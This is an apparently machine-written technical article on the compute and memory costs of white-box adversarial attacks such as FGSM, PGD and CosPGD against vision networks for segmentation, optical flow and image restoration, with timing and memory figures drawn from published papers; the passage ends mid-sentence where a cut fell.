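# The cost of white-box adversarial attacks, and why it is hard to benchmark them across vision tasks

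## What a white-box attack does and why its cost matters

A white-box adversarial attack uses a neural network's own gradients to find a small change to an input that makes the network's output wrong. In computer vision the input is an image, and the change, called an adversarial perturbation, is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers use these attacks to test how badly a network can fail when every pixel's brightness can change by a few levels. A strong attack takes a lot of computation because it sends each image forward through the network, and an error signal back, dozens or even hundreds of times.

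Tiny changes to an image can do so much damage because their effects add up across many input values. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this for the simplest case, a unit that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker shifts every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The increase grows with n even though no value moves by more than ε, and a colour image of 1280 × 720 pixels has about 2.8 million values. Random noise of the same size usually has little effect because the changes it makes to the sum cancel on average. The attacker needs to know which direction to shift each value, and the gradient provides this.

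### What the attacker may do and know

A claim that a network is robust means little without a threat model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes a threat model as a set of assumptions about the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be untargeted (push the output away from the correct answer) or targeted (push it towards an answer the attacker chooses).

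An attacker's capability is usually defined by a norm constraint, which limits the size of the perturbation to at most ε. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no single value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so an attacker can concentrate most of the change in a few pixels.

A white-box attacker has the complete network, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker needs a substitute for those gradients, and the survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) lists the usual ones, such as estimating the gradient from the network's outputs or using perturbations that carry over from one network to another.

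Few real attackers have the weights of the system they want to fool, and few would keep their changes within an ℓ∞ limit. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm-constrained threat models are highly limited and match real threats poorly. They argue that testing is still useful because a network that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones, and a network that withstands white-box attackers also withstands black-box attackers, who know less, though neither implication holds in reverse.

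Attacks are also useful for testing a network that no criminal will ever target. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attacker who searches for the failure can find it, and if a powerful search finds none, that is strong evidence that the failure won't occur by chance either.

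What such a search tries to measure is the worst-case loss, where the loss L is a number that grows as the network's output f(x) gets further from the correct answer y:

worst-case loss = average over images x of [ maximum over allowed δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

Computing that inner maximum exactly is usually infeasible for a network of practical size. An attack instead finds an allowed δ with a high loss, and the true maximum is at least as high. An attack can therefore make a network look safer than it is, but never more fragile. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) treats the usual evaluations as a tractable surrogate for the true risk. The surrogate's accuracy depends on how thoroughly the attack searches, and a more thorough search takes more compute.

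### From one gradient step to many

The cheapest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once, keeps only the sign for each value, and moves every value by the full ε:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(f(x), y))

For a linear model such as logistic regression, FGSM gives the best possible ℓ∞ perturbation. A deep network is not linear, so the gradient at the clean image may point the wrong way once the image has been perturbed. This error is the tradeoff for FGSM's speed, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses that the attack was designed to be fast rather than optimal.

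Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and looks at the gradient again after each one. With clean image x, step size α and T iterations, the untargeted ℓ∞ version runs as follows:

1. Add to every value of x a random number between −ε and +ε. The result, clipped to the valid range, is x₀.
2. Run xₜ forward through the network and compute the loss L(f(xₜ), y).
3. Run backward to get the gradient g of that loss with respect to xₜ.
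4. Take a signed step: z = xₜ + α · sign(g).
5. Project onto the ε-ball: compute δ = z − x and cut every entry of δ back to the range from −ε to +ε. (For ℓ2, shrink the whole vector if its length exceeds ε.)
6. Clip x + δ to valid pixel values, usually 0 to 1. This is xₜ₊₁. Return to step 2 until T iterations are complete.

A targeted attack puts the desired output in place of y and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

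Take one pixel value of 0.500, with ε = 8/255 ≈ 0.0314 and α = 0.01, a common setting for attacks on segmentation networks. The value may roam between 0.4686 and 0.5314. Say the random start adds 0.012 and the gradient at this pixel comes out positive twice and then negative:

| Iteration | Value before | Sign of gradient | After the step | After projection and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5120 | + | 0.5220 | 0.5220 |
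| 2 | 0.5220 | + | 0.5320 | 0.5314 |
| 3 | 0.5314 | − | 0.5214 | 0.5214 |

In the second iteration, the step overshoots the ε limit and the projection pulls it back. The final clipping has no effect here, but it would stop a pixel that started at 0.990 from rising above 1, well short of its ε limit. Given a positive gradient at the clean image, FGSM would have moved the pixel straight to 0.5314 and left it there, because it computes the gradient only once and can't respond when the sign changes.

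With the same numbers, an attack needs at least seven iterations to move a value across the whole allowed interval in steps of 0.01. A value that starts at the bottom edge will still be slightly below its clean value after three iterations, even if every step increases it.

Each PGD iteration needs one forward and one backward pass, which together make one gradient evaluation, a convenient unit for the cost of an attack. FGSM needs one gradient evaluation per image, and PGD with T iterations needs T. Many robustness evaluations also restart the attack from new random starting points, so R runs of T iterations need R × T gradient evaluations per image.

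Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measured how much extra iterations reduce a classifier's accuracy. They trained a classifier to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and then attacked it with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. It correctly classified 87.3% of clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 iterations of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 iterations. Testing this network with FGSM alone would therefore have overstated its accuracy under attack by at least ten percentage points. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their network scored 95.6% under FGSM and 89.3% under 100 iterations of PGD from each of 20 starting points, which took up to 2,000 gradient evaluations per image.

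Mądry and colleagues also gave the main argument for treating PGD as a standard. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five example images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack limited to gradient information would find much higher losses than PGD does. Their experiments used small image classifiers, however, and PGD can also fail when a network's gradients don't guide it towards damaging perturbations that other methods can still find. Carlini and colleagues describe this effect, called gradient masking. They warn that running existing attacks at default settings is not enough to test a defence, and report that most defences proposed up to then had quickly turned out to rest on incorrect or incomplete evaluations.

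### Three tasks with an answer at every pixel

A classifier gives one label per image, while a dense prediction network gives one or more values for every pixel. The comparisons discussed here cover three dense prediction tasks.

Semantic segmentation assigns each pixel a class, such as road or person. The usual metric is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, the intersection is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the ground truth assign to that class, and the union is the number that at least one of them assigns to it. mIoU is the intersection divided by the union, averaged over the classes, and a perfect score is 100%.

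Optical flow estimates how far and in which direction each pixel moves between two consecutive video frames. The end-point error (EPE) is the Euclidean distance between two flow vectors, averaged over the image. If the network predicts a movement of 3 pixels across and 4 down where nothing moved, the EPE at that pixel is 5.

Image restoration turns a blurred or noisy picture into a clean one. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels, falls as the mean squared difference between the restored image and the true clean image rises. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the local structure of the two images and equals 1 when they are identical.

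PGD carries over to all three with one alteration, which is that the loss becomes the sum of the losses at all pixels. Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023), in *CosPGD*, attacked networks for each task under an ℓ∞ constraint of about 8/255. Some of their results for plain PGD:

| Task and network | Dataset | Score | Before the attack | After 20 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, DeepLabV3 | PASCAL VOC 2012 | mIoU | 76.17% | 6.84% |
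| Optical flow, RAFT | KITTI 2015 | EPE from the network's original prediction | 0 by definition | 24.6 pixels |
| Deblurring, NAFNet | GoPro | PSNR; SSIM | 32.87 dB; 0.961 | 5.95 dB; 0.071 |

The flow attack was targeted, with "no motion anywhere" as the target, while the other two were untargeted. A PSNR of 5.95 dB means a typical error of roughly half the full brightness range, caused by an input change of about 3% of that range. All three networks fail badly, but the table can't be used to tell which task is the most fragile, because percentage points of overlap, pixels of motion and decibels can't be converted into one another.

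Because PGD maximises a loss summed over pixels, it can also keep raising that loss at pixels that are already wrong while leaving correct ones unchanged, which does not lower the benchmark score. On DeepLabV3, the model's mIoU under PGD stays around 7% from the tenth iteration to the hundredth. Agnihotri and colleagues' own attack, CosPGD, weights each pixel's loss by how well the prediction there still matches the truth, and it brings mIoU close to zero. On dense tasks, then, PGD run for many iterations can still be a weak attack by the score that people report. This does not refute Mądry and colleagues' conjecture, which was about the value of the loss.

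### Ranking networks and ranking attacks

Agnihotri and colleagues, who presented CosPGD at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, write in an appendix on its limitations that "all white-box adversarial attacks are time and memory consuming", and that benchmarking them across several tasks, datasets and networks takes a great deal of time. They give no figures with this statement, and they were promoting their own attack on the grounds that it needs fewer iterations. "All" is too strong for time, since FGSM needs only one gradient evaluation per image, though even that requires the memory for a full backward pass. The statement is fair for the iterated attacks that give trustworthy results, and running times in the rest of the paper support it.

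How much an attack's compute matters depends on what the benchmark is for. Some benchmarks test which network is more robust and use attacks only to measure that. The attack has to be strong enough on every trained model (one architecture with one set of weights), but its efficiency affects only the expense of running the benchmark. Such a benchmark may even run several attacks and keep the most damaging result for each image. Other benchmarks test which attack is stronger. The networks are then held fixed and compute is part of the result, because an attack that wins with ten times as many gradient evaluations may simply have searched for longer.

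The two purposes are hard to separate because a weak attack can rank networks in the wrong order. DeepLabV3 and PSPNet, another segmentation network, have nearly equal clean scores on PASCAL VOC 2012 (76.17% and 76.78% mIoU). In Agnihotri and colleagues' results, PSPNet looks more robust after three iterations of PGD, with 13.79% against DeepLabV3's 10.69%. After ten iterations, DeepLabV3 is ahead, with 7.02% against PSPNet's 5.44%. An evaluation that stopped at three iterations to save compute would have reported the opposite ranking.

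Comparisons of attacks have often been unreliable, even in image classification, where each run takes comparatively little compute. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) observe in *AttackBench* that each new attack appears to outperform earlier ones, but the tests use different networks, settings and numbers of forward and backward passes. Giving every attack the same number of iterations does not equalize the number of passes, because one attack may need a single forward and backward pass per iteration while another runs restarts or an internal search for good settings. When Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks under a common limit on passes, very few outperformed all the rest.

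Researchers keep publishing new attacks. *SDM* (2026) proposes one as a more reliable benchmark for defences, and *TsallisPGD* (2026) proposes another specifically for semantic segmentation. A network's score under attack is only an upper limit on its robustness, so each new attack could lower the scores of networks that withstood earlier ones. The only way to find out is to test every network again with the new attack.

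## Where the time goes

The time needed to test another network, or to repeat a test with a new attack, is fairly easy to predict. For PGD and attacks built like it, the running time is roughly

total time ≈ N × R × T × (t_f + t_b) + C

Here N is the number of images, R is the number of runs per image, and T is the number of iterations per run. The average times per image for a forward and a backward pass are t_f and t_b. C is an overhead that does not depend on T. It covers loading the network and the images, saving the results, and one last forward pass to score the finished perturbation.

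Suppose a forward pass and a backward pass each take 0.05 seconds per image. An ordinary test on 1,000 clean images then takes 50 seconds. One run of PGD with 40 iterations takes 4,000 seconds, or about 67 minutes, and five runs take more than five and a half hours. Leaving out overhead, an attack takes R × T × (1 + t_b/t_f) times as long as an ordinary test, where R is the number of runs, T is the number of iterations per run, and t_f and t_b are the times for a forward and a backward pass. In this example, that is 80 times as long for one run and 400 times for all five.

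In a convolutional network, the time for both the forward and backward passes grows roughly in proportion to the number of pixels. The 1280 × 720 photographs in the deblurring dataset GoPro have 18 times as many pixels as the 224 × 224 inputs common in image classification, so even a network with the same layers would take far longer per image.

### What can run in parallel

The perturbation for one image does not depend on any other image, so a GPU can process as many images at once as its memory allows, and ten GPUs can each take a tenth of the dataset. Restarts are also independent of one another and can run in parallel.

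The iterations of an attack have to run one after another because each starts from the image that the previous one produced, as *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget* (2025) explains. Ten GPUs therefore can't speed up a 40-iteration attack on one image by running four iterations each. Dividing the images among more GPUs shortens the wait, but total GPU time stays about the same, and the wait can't fall below the time for 40 successive gradient evaluations on one image.

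The same paper reports significant redundancy between the computations of different iterations. This is plausible because a PGD step changes each pixel value by at most α, so many intermediate results in the network will barely change. An attack that reused some of them could make each iteration faster, although the iterations would still have to run in order.

### Why an input gradient costs less than a training step

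Training a network also takes a forward and a backward pass, but its backward pass computes more than an attack's does. In a convolutional layer, the forward pass multiplies the layer's inputs by its weights. The backward pass multiplies the gradient at the layer's outputs by the same weights to get the gradient at its inputs, then passes that gradient to the previous layer. Training also multiplies the output gradient by the stored inputs to find out how to change the weights. An attack doesn't change the weights, so it can skip this multiplication.

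All three products need about the same number of multiplications. For a layer that applies 3 × 3 filters to 64 input channels and produces 64 output channels of 512 × 512 pixels, each product takes 64 × 64 × 9 × 512 × 512 multiplications, or about 9.7 billion. A training step computes all three products and an attack iteration computes two, so an attack iteration needs about two-thirds of the arithmetic of a training step on the same image. By this count, a 40-iteration attack on one image needs as much arithmetic as about 27 training steps on it.

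The saving depends on how the programmer writes the attack. In PyTorch, a common deep-learning library, a general call to the backward function computes gradients for all weights still marked as trainable, even if the attack discards those gradients. The time saved may also differ from the arithmetic saved, because GPUs spend part of their time moving data.

Even FGSM, which evaluates only one gradient, is limited by the time the backward pass takes. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) removes that pass by using a linear regression to predict the input gradient from the network's intermediate results in the forward pass. It reports 532% higher throughput, or 6.3 times as many adversarial images in the same time. Removing the backward pass would only double throughput if it takes as long as a forward pass, or triple it if it takes twice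 as long. The rest of the gain must come from other savings, or from backward passes that run much more slowly than their operation count suggests. The predicted gradients recover much, but not all, of FGSM's effect, so the faster attack is also weaker.

### Measured times for segmentation and optical flow

Agnihotri and colleagues published running times that make it possible to check the formula. They timed CosPGD against plain PGD on optical flow, and against SegPGD on segmentation. SegPGD is an earlier variant of PGD that gives correctly and incorrectly classified pixels different weights in the loss. UNet is a segmentation network, KITTI contains driving scenes, and Sintel is an animated film in two renderings, both of which the timing covers. All times are in minutes:

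| Network and dataset | Attack | 3 iterations | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNet, PASCAL VOC 2012 | SegPGD | 28.73 | 36.33 | 58.72 | 88.93 | 163.15 |
| UNet, PASCAL VOC 2012 | CosPGD | 26.67 | 36.75 | 54.45 | 97.08 | 165.35 |
| RAFT, KITTI | PGD | 5.90 | 7.73 | 12.23 | 20.98 | 37.45 |
| RAFT, KITTI | CosPGD | 6.00 | 7.85 | 12.15 | 21.03 | 38.28 |
| RAFT, Sintel | PGD | 69.87 | 97.47 | 158.28 | 297.40 | 557.97 |
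| RAFT, Sintel | CosPGD | 73.68 | 102.77 | 160.40 | 287.82 | 602.08 |

(The timing table labels the driving dataset KITTI 2012, while the paper's description of its experiments gives KITTI 2015.)

If the formula holds, time should rise along a straight line as iterations increase. The slope is the time per iteration for the whole dataset, and the line's value at zero iterations is the overhead C. For SegPGD, 37 extra iterations add 134.42 minutes, which gives 3.63 minutes per iteration. Subtracting three of those from 28.73 leaves an overhead of 17.8 minutes. The same calculation for PGD on the two flow datasets gives the other lines:

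| Run | Minutes per iteration | Overhead, minutes | At 5: line / measured | At 10: line / measured | At 20: line / measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegPGD, UNet, PASCAL VOC | 3.63 | 17.8 | 36.0 / 36.3 | 54.2 / 58.7 | 90.5 / 88.9 |
| PGD, RAFT, KITTI | 0.85 | 3.3 | 7.6 / 7.7 | 11.9 / 12.2 | 20.4 / 21.0 |
| PGD, RAFT, Sintel | 13.2 | 30.3 | 96.3 / 97.5 | 162.2 / 158.3 | 294.1 / 297.4 |

Eight of the nine measured values in between fall within about 3% of the line. The exception is SegPGD at ten iterations, which took 8% longer than predicted. The number of iterations therefore accounts for nearly all the difference in running time between short and long runs.

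The overhead is large enough to distort estimates from short tests. It makes up 62% of SegPGD's time at three iterations and 11% at 40. Scaling the three-iteration time in proportion to 40 iterations gives an estimate of 383 minutes, but the real run took 163. Agnihotri and colleagues note that their times include loading the data and saving the results, including images. A benchmark that saved only scores would probably have less overhead, but each iteration would take about as long.

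PASCAL VOC's validation set has 1,449 images, so 3.63 minutes per iteration is about 0.15 seconds per image. A single 40-iteration attack takes about six seconds of GPU time per image, plus overhead.

These figures can't show whether segmentation or optical flow takes more compute to attack, because the UNet runs used RTX 3090 GPUs, the flow runs used a V100 each, and the networks and number of images also differed. The two flow datasets are easier to compare because the network and GPU type were the same. An iteration on Sintel took more than 15 times as long as one on KITTI, probably in large part because Sintel has more frame pairs. Changing the dataset can therefore affect running time far more than changing the attack. The timings don't cover image restoration, although the same paper attacks several deblurring and denoising networks.

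### Whether different attacks cost the same per iteration

Agnihotri and colleagues call the time differences between attacks "negligible" at equal numbers of iterations, because CosPGD's extra operations take almost no time. Their argument that CosPGD takes less time to run depends on this.

Their largest flow run seems to contradict them. At 40 iterations on Sintel, CosPGD took 602.08 minutes and PGD took 557.97, so CosPGD was 44 minutes (about 8%) slower. But at 20 iterations, CosPGD was 3% faster. CosPGD's time per iteration on Sintel also varies. Each iteration adds 12.6 minutes between the 3-iteration and 20-iteration runs, and 15.7 minutes between the 20-iteration and 40-iteration runs. Nothing in the method takes longer after the twentieth iteration. A busy machine or a slow disk is a more likely cause, but the table gives only one time per setting and no measure of spread, so this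 can't be confirmed.

The operation count also supports the claim. CosPGD normalises the network's outputs and compares them with the target at every pixel. For a segmentation network with 21 classes and a 512 × 512 output, that takes a handful of operations on each of 5.5 million values. The single convolutional layer in the earlier example takes 9.7 billion multiplications in each direction, and a network has dozens of layers. Optical flow has only two output values per pixel, so CosPGD adds even less work there.

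CosPGD may still be slightly slower. It took longer in 11 of the 15 pairs of runs, and its total time was about 1% higher than SegPGD's on PASCAL VOC, 1% higher than PGD's on KITTI and 4% higher than PGD's on Sintel. Even an 8% difference would be small compared with the effect of going from 10 to 40 iterations, which multiplies PGD's time on Sintel by 3.5. For these three attacks, the number of iterations is a fair measure of running time, though this is not true of every attack.

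### Networks that run repeatedly for one prediction

The formula treats a forward pass as one trip through the network, but some vision models repeat part or all of their computation before they give an answer. The formula includes these repetitions in t_f and t_b without showing them separately, and every attack iteration runs all of them.

RAFT (Teed and Deng, 2020) is a mild case. It extracts features from both video frames once and compares all pairs of features once. A small recurrent unit then starts from an estimate of zero motion everywhere and corrects it repeatedly. Teed and Deng use 12 updates in training, but 24 to evaluate on KITTI and 32 on Sintel. Agnihotri and colleagues followed the same evaluation procedure, so 40 attack iterations on a Sintel frame pair would mean 1,280 updates forward and another 1,280 backward.

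The cost of RAFT rises more slowly than the number of updates because the first two stages, extracting features and comparing them, run only once. On 1088 × 1920 video, Teed and Deng measured 550 milliseconds for a forward pass with 12 updates, including 95 milliseconds for comparing features. The remaining 455 milliseconds cover feature extraction and all 12 updates, so each update takes at most about 38 milliseconds, and going from 12 updates to 32 would add at most about 0.76 seconds.

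Most of the later updates improve accuracy only a little. In one of Teed and Deng's tests on Sintel, the end-point error was 1.61 pixels after 8 updates, 1.43 after 32 and 1.40 after 200. An attacker could save time by computing gradients through only 8 updates, but those gradients would come from a slightly different network from the one under test, so the perturbation might work less well on the full version.

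When training RAFT, Teed and Deng also stop the gradient at the previous flow estimate in each update, so that it goes back only through the new correction. An attack that keeps this setting gets only part of the true gradient. It also saves little time, because the recurrent unit's internal state still links the updates and the backward pass has to go through all of them.

Image restoration with generative models can repeat much more. A diffusion model starts from a noisy image and removes the noise over many steps, with at least one run of a large network at each. In flow matching, the network predicts a velocity, meaning how fast and in which direction every pixel value should change, and a solver follows it in small steps towards a restored image. With S steps, the simplest solver does this:

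1. Start from an image z₀, which may be random noise or the degraded photograph with some noise added.
2. Run the network on zₖ to get the velocity v(zₖ, k/S).
3. Set zₖ₊₁ = zₖ + v(zₖ, k/S)/S, and return to step 2 until S steps are complete.

In a PGD attack on the complete procedure, each iteration must run forward and backward through all S steps, so T iterations require T × S forward and T × S backward passes through the network. With 40 iterations and 100 steps, that is 4,000 of each per image, all in sequence. If one forward and one backward pass together took 0.1 seconds, a single image would take 400 seconds, and 3,000 images would take one GPU about 14 days.

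### How researchers attack multi-step models

Diffusion purification defends against adversarial attacks by using a diffusion model to clean an image before passing it to a classifier. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) proposes such a defence and notes that a strong attack on it needs the full gradient of the whole sampling process. To make its own evaluation practical, it replaces repeated resampling with a single resampling at each step. This greatly reduces the time because the network runs only one additional time per step, but the backward pass still has to cover two network runs for every step.

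Other methods reduce memory use but not running time. *DiffAttack* (2023) computes the gradient one segment of the process at a time. Its memory use stays almost constant up to 1,000 steps, but its running time is comparable to that of the ordinary method. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) notes that the adjoint method also obtains full gradients with constant memory but does not reduce the time complexity.

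A recent study of restoration avoided gradients through the sampler entirely. Hotegni, Sonntag and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz-Controlled Flow Matching for Robust Image Restoration*, trained flow-matching models to restore degraded photographs of faces, with the aim of making the output less sensitive to small changes in the input. They tested these and several existing methods on 3,000 images of 512 × 512 pixels, using a black-box attack called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA). SPSA shifts all pixel values at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and estimates from the two outputs which way to move. Hotegni and colleagues ran 20 iterations with two queries each, so an attack on one image needed 40 complete restorations. The number of network runs behind those 40 restorations depends on the method:

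| Restoration method | Steps per restoration | Steps for 40 queries |
|---|---|---|
| OSDFace | 1 | 40 |
| FlowIE | 4 | 160 |
| ELIR | 5 | 200 |
| DiffBIR | 50 | 2,000 |
| PMRF | 100 | 4,000 |
| Hotegni and colleagues' own models | 100 | 4,000 |

For a 100-step model, one attack on all 3,000 images takes 12 million steps. Hotegni and colleagues ran two attacks per method, one with an ℓ2 constraint and one with an ℓ∞ constraint.

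SPSA didn't necessarily save them time. Twenty iterations of PGD through 100 steps need 2,000 forward and 2,000 backward passes. If a backward pass takes about as long as a forward one, these take about as long as SPSA's 4,000 forward passes. The advantage they mention is that SPSA only needs to query the restoration procedure. SPSA also doesn't need to store intermediate results for a backward pass.

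SPSA gets much less information for the same computation. A colour image of 512 × 512 pixels has 786,432 values, and 20 iterations test only 20 random directions, while a single gradient covers every value. This makes the results harder to interpret. Hotegni and colleagues measured the ratio of the change in the output to the change in the input. Under the ℓ2 constraint, the average ratio was 12.82 for ELIR, with five steps, and 0.47 for PMRF, with 100 steps. PMRF may be that stable, or the search may have missed the directions in which it is fragile. An attack with full gradients could help show which explanation is right.

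Hotegni and colleagues did use gradients during training, but with a method that takes less computation than the full calculation. They picked individual points along the path from degraded to clean image and searched at each one for a perturbation that changed the predicted velocity as much as possible. The search took one gradient step through one run of the network instead of all 100 solver steps, and they performed it only once every eight batches. This makes the individual velocity predictions less sensitive, but it doesn't find the input change that does the most damage after 100 solver steps.

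## Where the memory goes

Running a restoration model forward through 100 solver steps takes little more GPU memory than running one step, because the GPU can overwrite each layer's output once the next layer has used it. Computing a gradient through the same 100 steps requires many of those outputs again in the backward pass, so the GPU has to store them until then. This activation memory often determines how many images an attack can process at once, or whether it can run at all.

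### What a backward pass needs from the forward pass

Take a small network with two convolutions and a ReLU between them. A ReLU keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The forward pass computes:

1. a = W₁ ∗ x, the first convolution, with image x and weights W₁
2. h = ReLU(a)
3. o = W₂ ∗ h, the output, and then the loss L(o, y)

The backward pass goes through the same operations in reverse:

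4. Compute the gradient of the loss at o.
5. Apply the weights W₂ in transposed form to get the gradient at h.
6. Set that gradient to zero wherever a was negative. This gives the gradient at a.
7. Apply W₁ in transposed form to get the gradient at x, which the attack uses for its next step.

Steps 5 and 7 use only the weights, which are already in memory. Step 6 requires just one bit per entry of a, to record whether the entry was positive. Only the gradients for the weights require x and h, and an attack doesn't need those gradients, so it could discard both x and h.

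Other layers need more memory. Batch normalisation rescales each channel by a mean and a variance. In evaluation mode these are constants from training, so the backward pass needs no saved activations. In training mode they depend on the current images, so the gradient does too, and the backward pass needs saved activations. Softmax turns scores into positive weights p that add up to 1. If g is the gradient at its outputs, the gradient at input i is pᵢ(gᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼgⱼ), so the backward pass needs p. Attention, the main operation in transformers, multiplies pairs of quantities that both come from the image. The gradient for each factor contains the other, so both have to stay available.

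Standard software stores more than an attack requires. Bhatia and Dangel (2024), in *Lowering PyTorch's Memory Consumption for Selective Differentiation*, found that PyTorch's convolutions save their inputs even when the weights are frozen. They ran the segmentation network DeepLabV3 on 64 images of 224 × 224 pixels. Memory peaked at 22.82 GiB whether they computed gradients for the input only, as in an attack, or for all the weights. Computing only the input gradient cut the time for a forward and a backward pass from 0.93 to 0.73 seconds. This 21% saving is less than the one-third expected from the count of multiplications.

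One fix replaces several kinds of layer, including convolutions, ReLUs and batch normalisation. The new convolution discards its input if the weights are frozen, and the new ReLU stores a one-byte mask entry for each value instead of a 32-bit number. Replacing only the convolutions saves almost no memory, because a ReLU's output and the next convolution's input are the same array, which stays in memory as long as either layer keeps it. On the classifier ResNet-101, the new convolutions alone reduced memory from 7.83 to 7.78 GiB, and both replacements together reduced it to 5.24 GiB. DeepLabV3's memory use fell from 22.82 to 15.17 GiB.

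Those tests had batch normalisation in training mode. Attacks normally run on a network in evaluation mode, where the new batch normalisation layers can discard their inputs too, which saves more memory. Memory use fell from 26.81 to 10.45 GiB for the classifier EfficientNetV2-L and from 6.84 to 1.98 GiB for the object detector Faster R-CNN. Running times barely changed, and the gradients stayed the same.

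### How large the stored results are

A feature map stored as 32-bit (4-byte) numbers takes height × width × channels × 4 bytes. The table gives the size of a 64-channel map at full image resolution. The last column gives the largest single array in the optical flow network RAFT.

| Image size | One 64-channel feature map | RAFT's correlation volume |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 0.26 MB | – |
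| 224 × 224 | 12.8 MB | 2.5 MB |
| 1248 × 376 (KITTI, padded) | 120 MB | 215 MB |
| 1280 × 720 (GoPro) | 236 MB | 829 MB |
| 1920 × 1080 | 531 MB | 4.2 GB |
| 2496 × 752 (KITTI, doubled) | 481 MB | 3.4 GB |

A feature map for a GoPro photograph is 900 times as large as one for a CIFAR-10 image. A network that kept 40 such maps would need 9.4 GB for a single photograph. Most networks reduce the resolution in their middle layers. Halving a map's height and width while doubling its channels makes it half as large, so the layers at or near full resolution use most of the memory. Restoration networks need these layers to reproduce fine detail.

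RAFT's correlation volume grows faster than a feature map as the frames get larger. RAFT extracts 256 features at every position of a grid with one-eighth of the image's height and width, then takes the dot product of each feature vector from the first frame with each one from the second. A KITTI pair padded to 1248 × 376 has 156 × 47 = 7,332 positions per frame, so the volume has 7,332², or about 53.8 million, entries. RAFT also keeps three smaller copies, averaged over blocks of the second frame, which add about 68 MB. Doubling the height and width of the frames quadruples the number of positions in each, which makes a feature map four times as large and the correlation volume 16 times as large.

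In the ordinary implementation, an attack's backward pass builds a gradient for every entry of RAFT's correlation volume, which takes another array of the same size. The backward pass also needs intermediate results from all of RAFT's recurrent updates, whereas a plain prediction can discard them after each update.

*MEMFOF* (Bargatin, Chistov and colleagues, 2025) reports the memory needed to train a flow network of the same name, a relative of RAFT that compares three frames on a coarser grid. Training took 17.1 GB per GPU with four updates, and 22.8 GB with eight updates on crops of nearly the same size. Each extra update therefore added about 1.4 GB, even though part of the computation used 16-bit numbers.

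### Few measurements of attacks

Papers on dense prediction often report memory use, but usually only for prediction. For example, *FGD2HF* (2026) reports peak memory of 189 to 637 MB for the four sizes of its segmentation network, measured on one 512 × 512 image with gradient computation switched off. Readers cannot work out an attack's memory use from such a figure unless they know what each layer stores.

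Bargatin and colleagues measured prediction on pairs or short sequences of 1920 × 1080 frames, using a GPU with 24 GB. RAFT used 7.97 GB, roughly two-thirds of it for the correlation volume and its smaller copies. GMA, which adds an attention module to RAFT, used 13.26 GB. FlowFormer, a transformer, ran out of memory. MEMFOF used only 2.09 GB for prediction, but training it at the same resolution took 28.5 GB per GPU. Training stores weight gradients and optimiser data that an attack doesn't need, so an attack on MEMFOF should need less than 28.5 GB, though probably much more than 2.09 GB.

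*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (2025) directly compares the memory used for prediction and attack in image classification. The defence it proposes runs several slightly shifted copies of an image through the network and combines their features. With ResNet-50 and one 224 × 224 image, prediction used 346 MB of memory, while an attack with gradients through all the copies used 10,649 MB, 31 times as much. The paper presents this as an advantage of the defence because it makes strong attacks difficult in practice. But this protection is weak, since an attacker could get the same gradient with far less memory by processing the copies one at a time.

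Diffusion models need even more memory. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* reports using up to 25 GB to compute a gradient through only five denoising steps at 256 × 256 pixels, with a model that itself takes 2 GB. If each step adds about 4.6 GB, 100 steps would need about 460 GB.

The literature of 2025 and 2026 seems to lack systematic measurements of peak attack memory for segmentation, flow and restoration networks. Agnihotri and colleagues' timing table for CosPGD lists minutes and GPU types but not memory. Claims that attacks on dense prediction use a lot of memory therefore rest mainly on calculations like those above and on measurements of related cases.

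### How memory turns into time and missing results

Bhatia and Dangel's 22.82 GiB for 64 images comes to about 0.36 GiB per image. If memory grows in proportion to the number of pixels, an attack on the unmodified DeepLabV3 needs about 1.9 GiB per image at 512 × 512 and 6.6 GiB at 1280 × 720. A 24 GB GPU could then hold at most 12 of the smaller images at once, or three of the larger.

Smaller batches don't change the result of an attack on a frozen network in evaluation mode, but they can slow it down, because too few images may leave some of the GPU's processors idle. The slowdown depends on the network, and a single large photograph may already keep the GPU busy. Training sometimes needs smaller batches too. *RAFT-DVC* (2026), which adapts RAFT to three-dimensional scans, trained two versions of its network on eight samples at a time but had to split the eight into two groups of four for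 the third.

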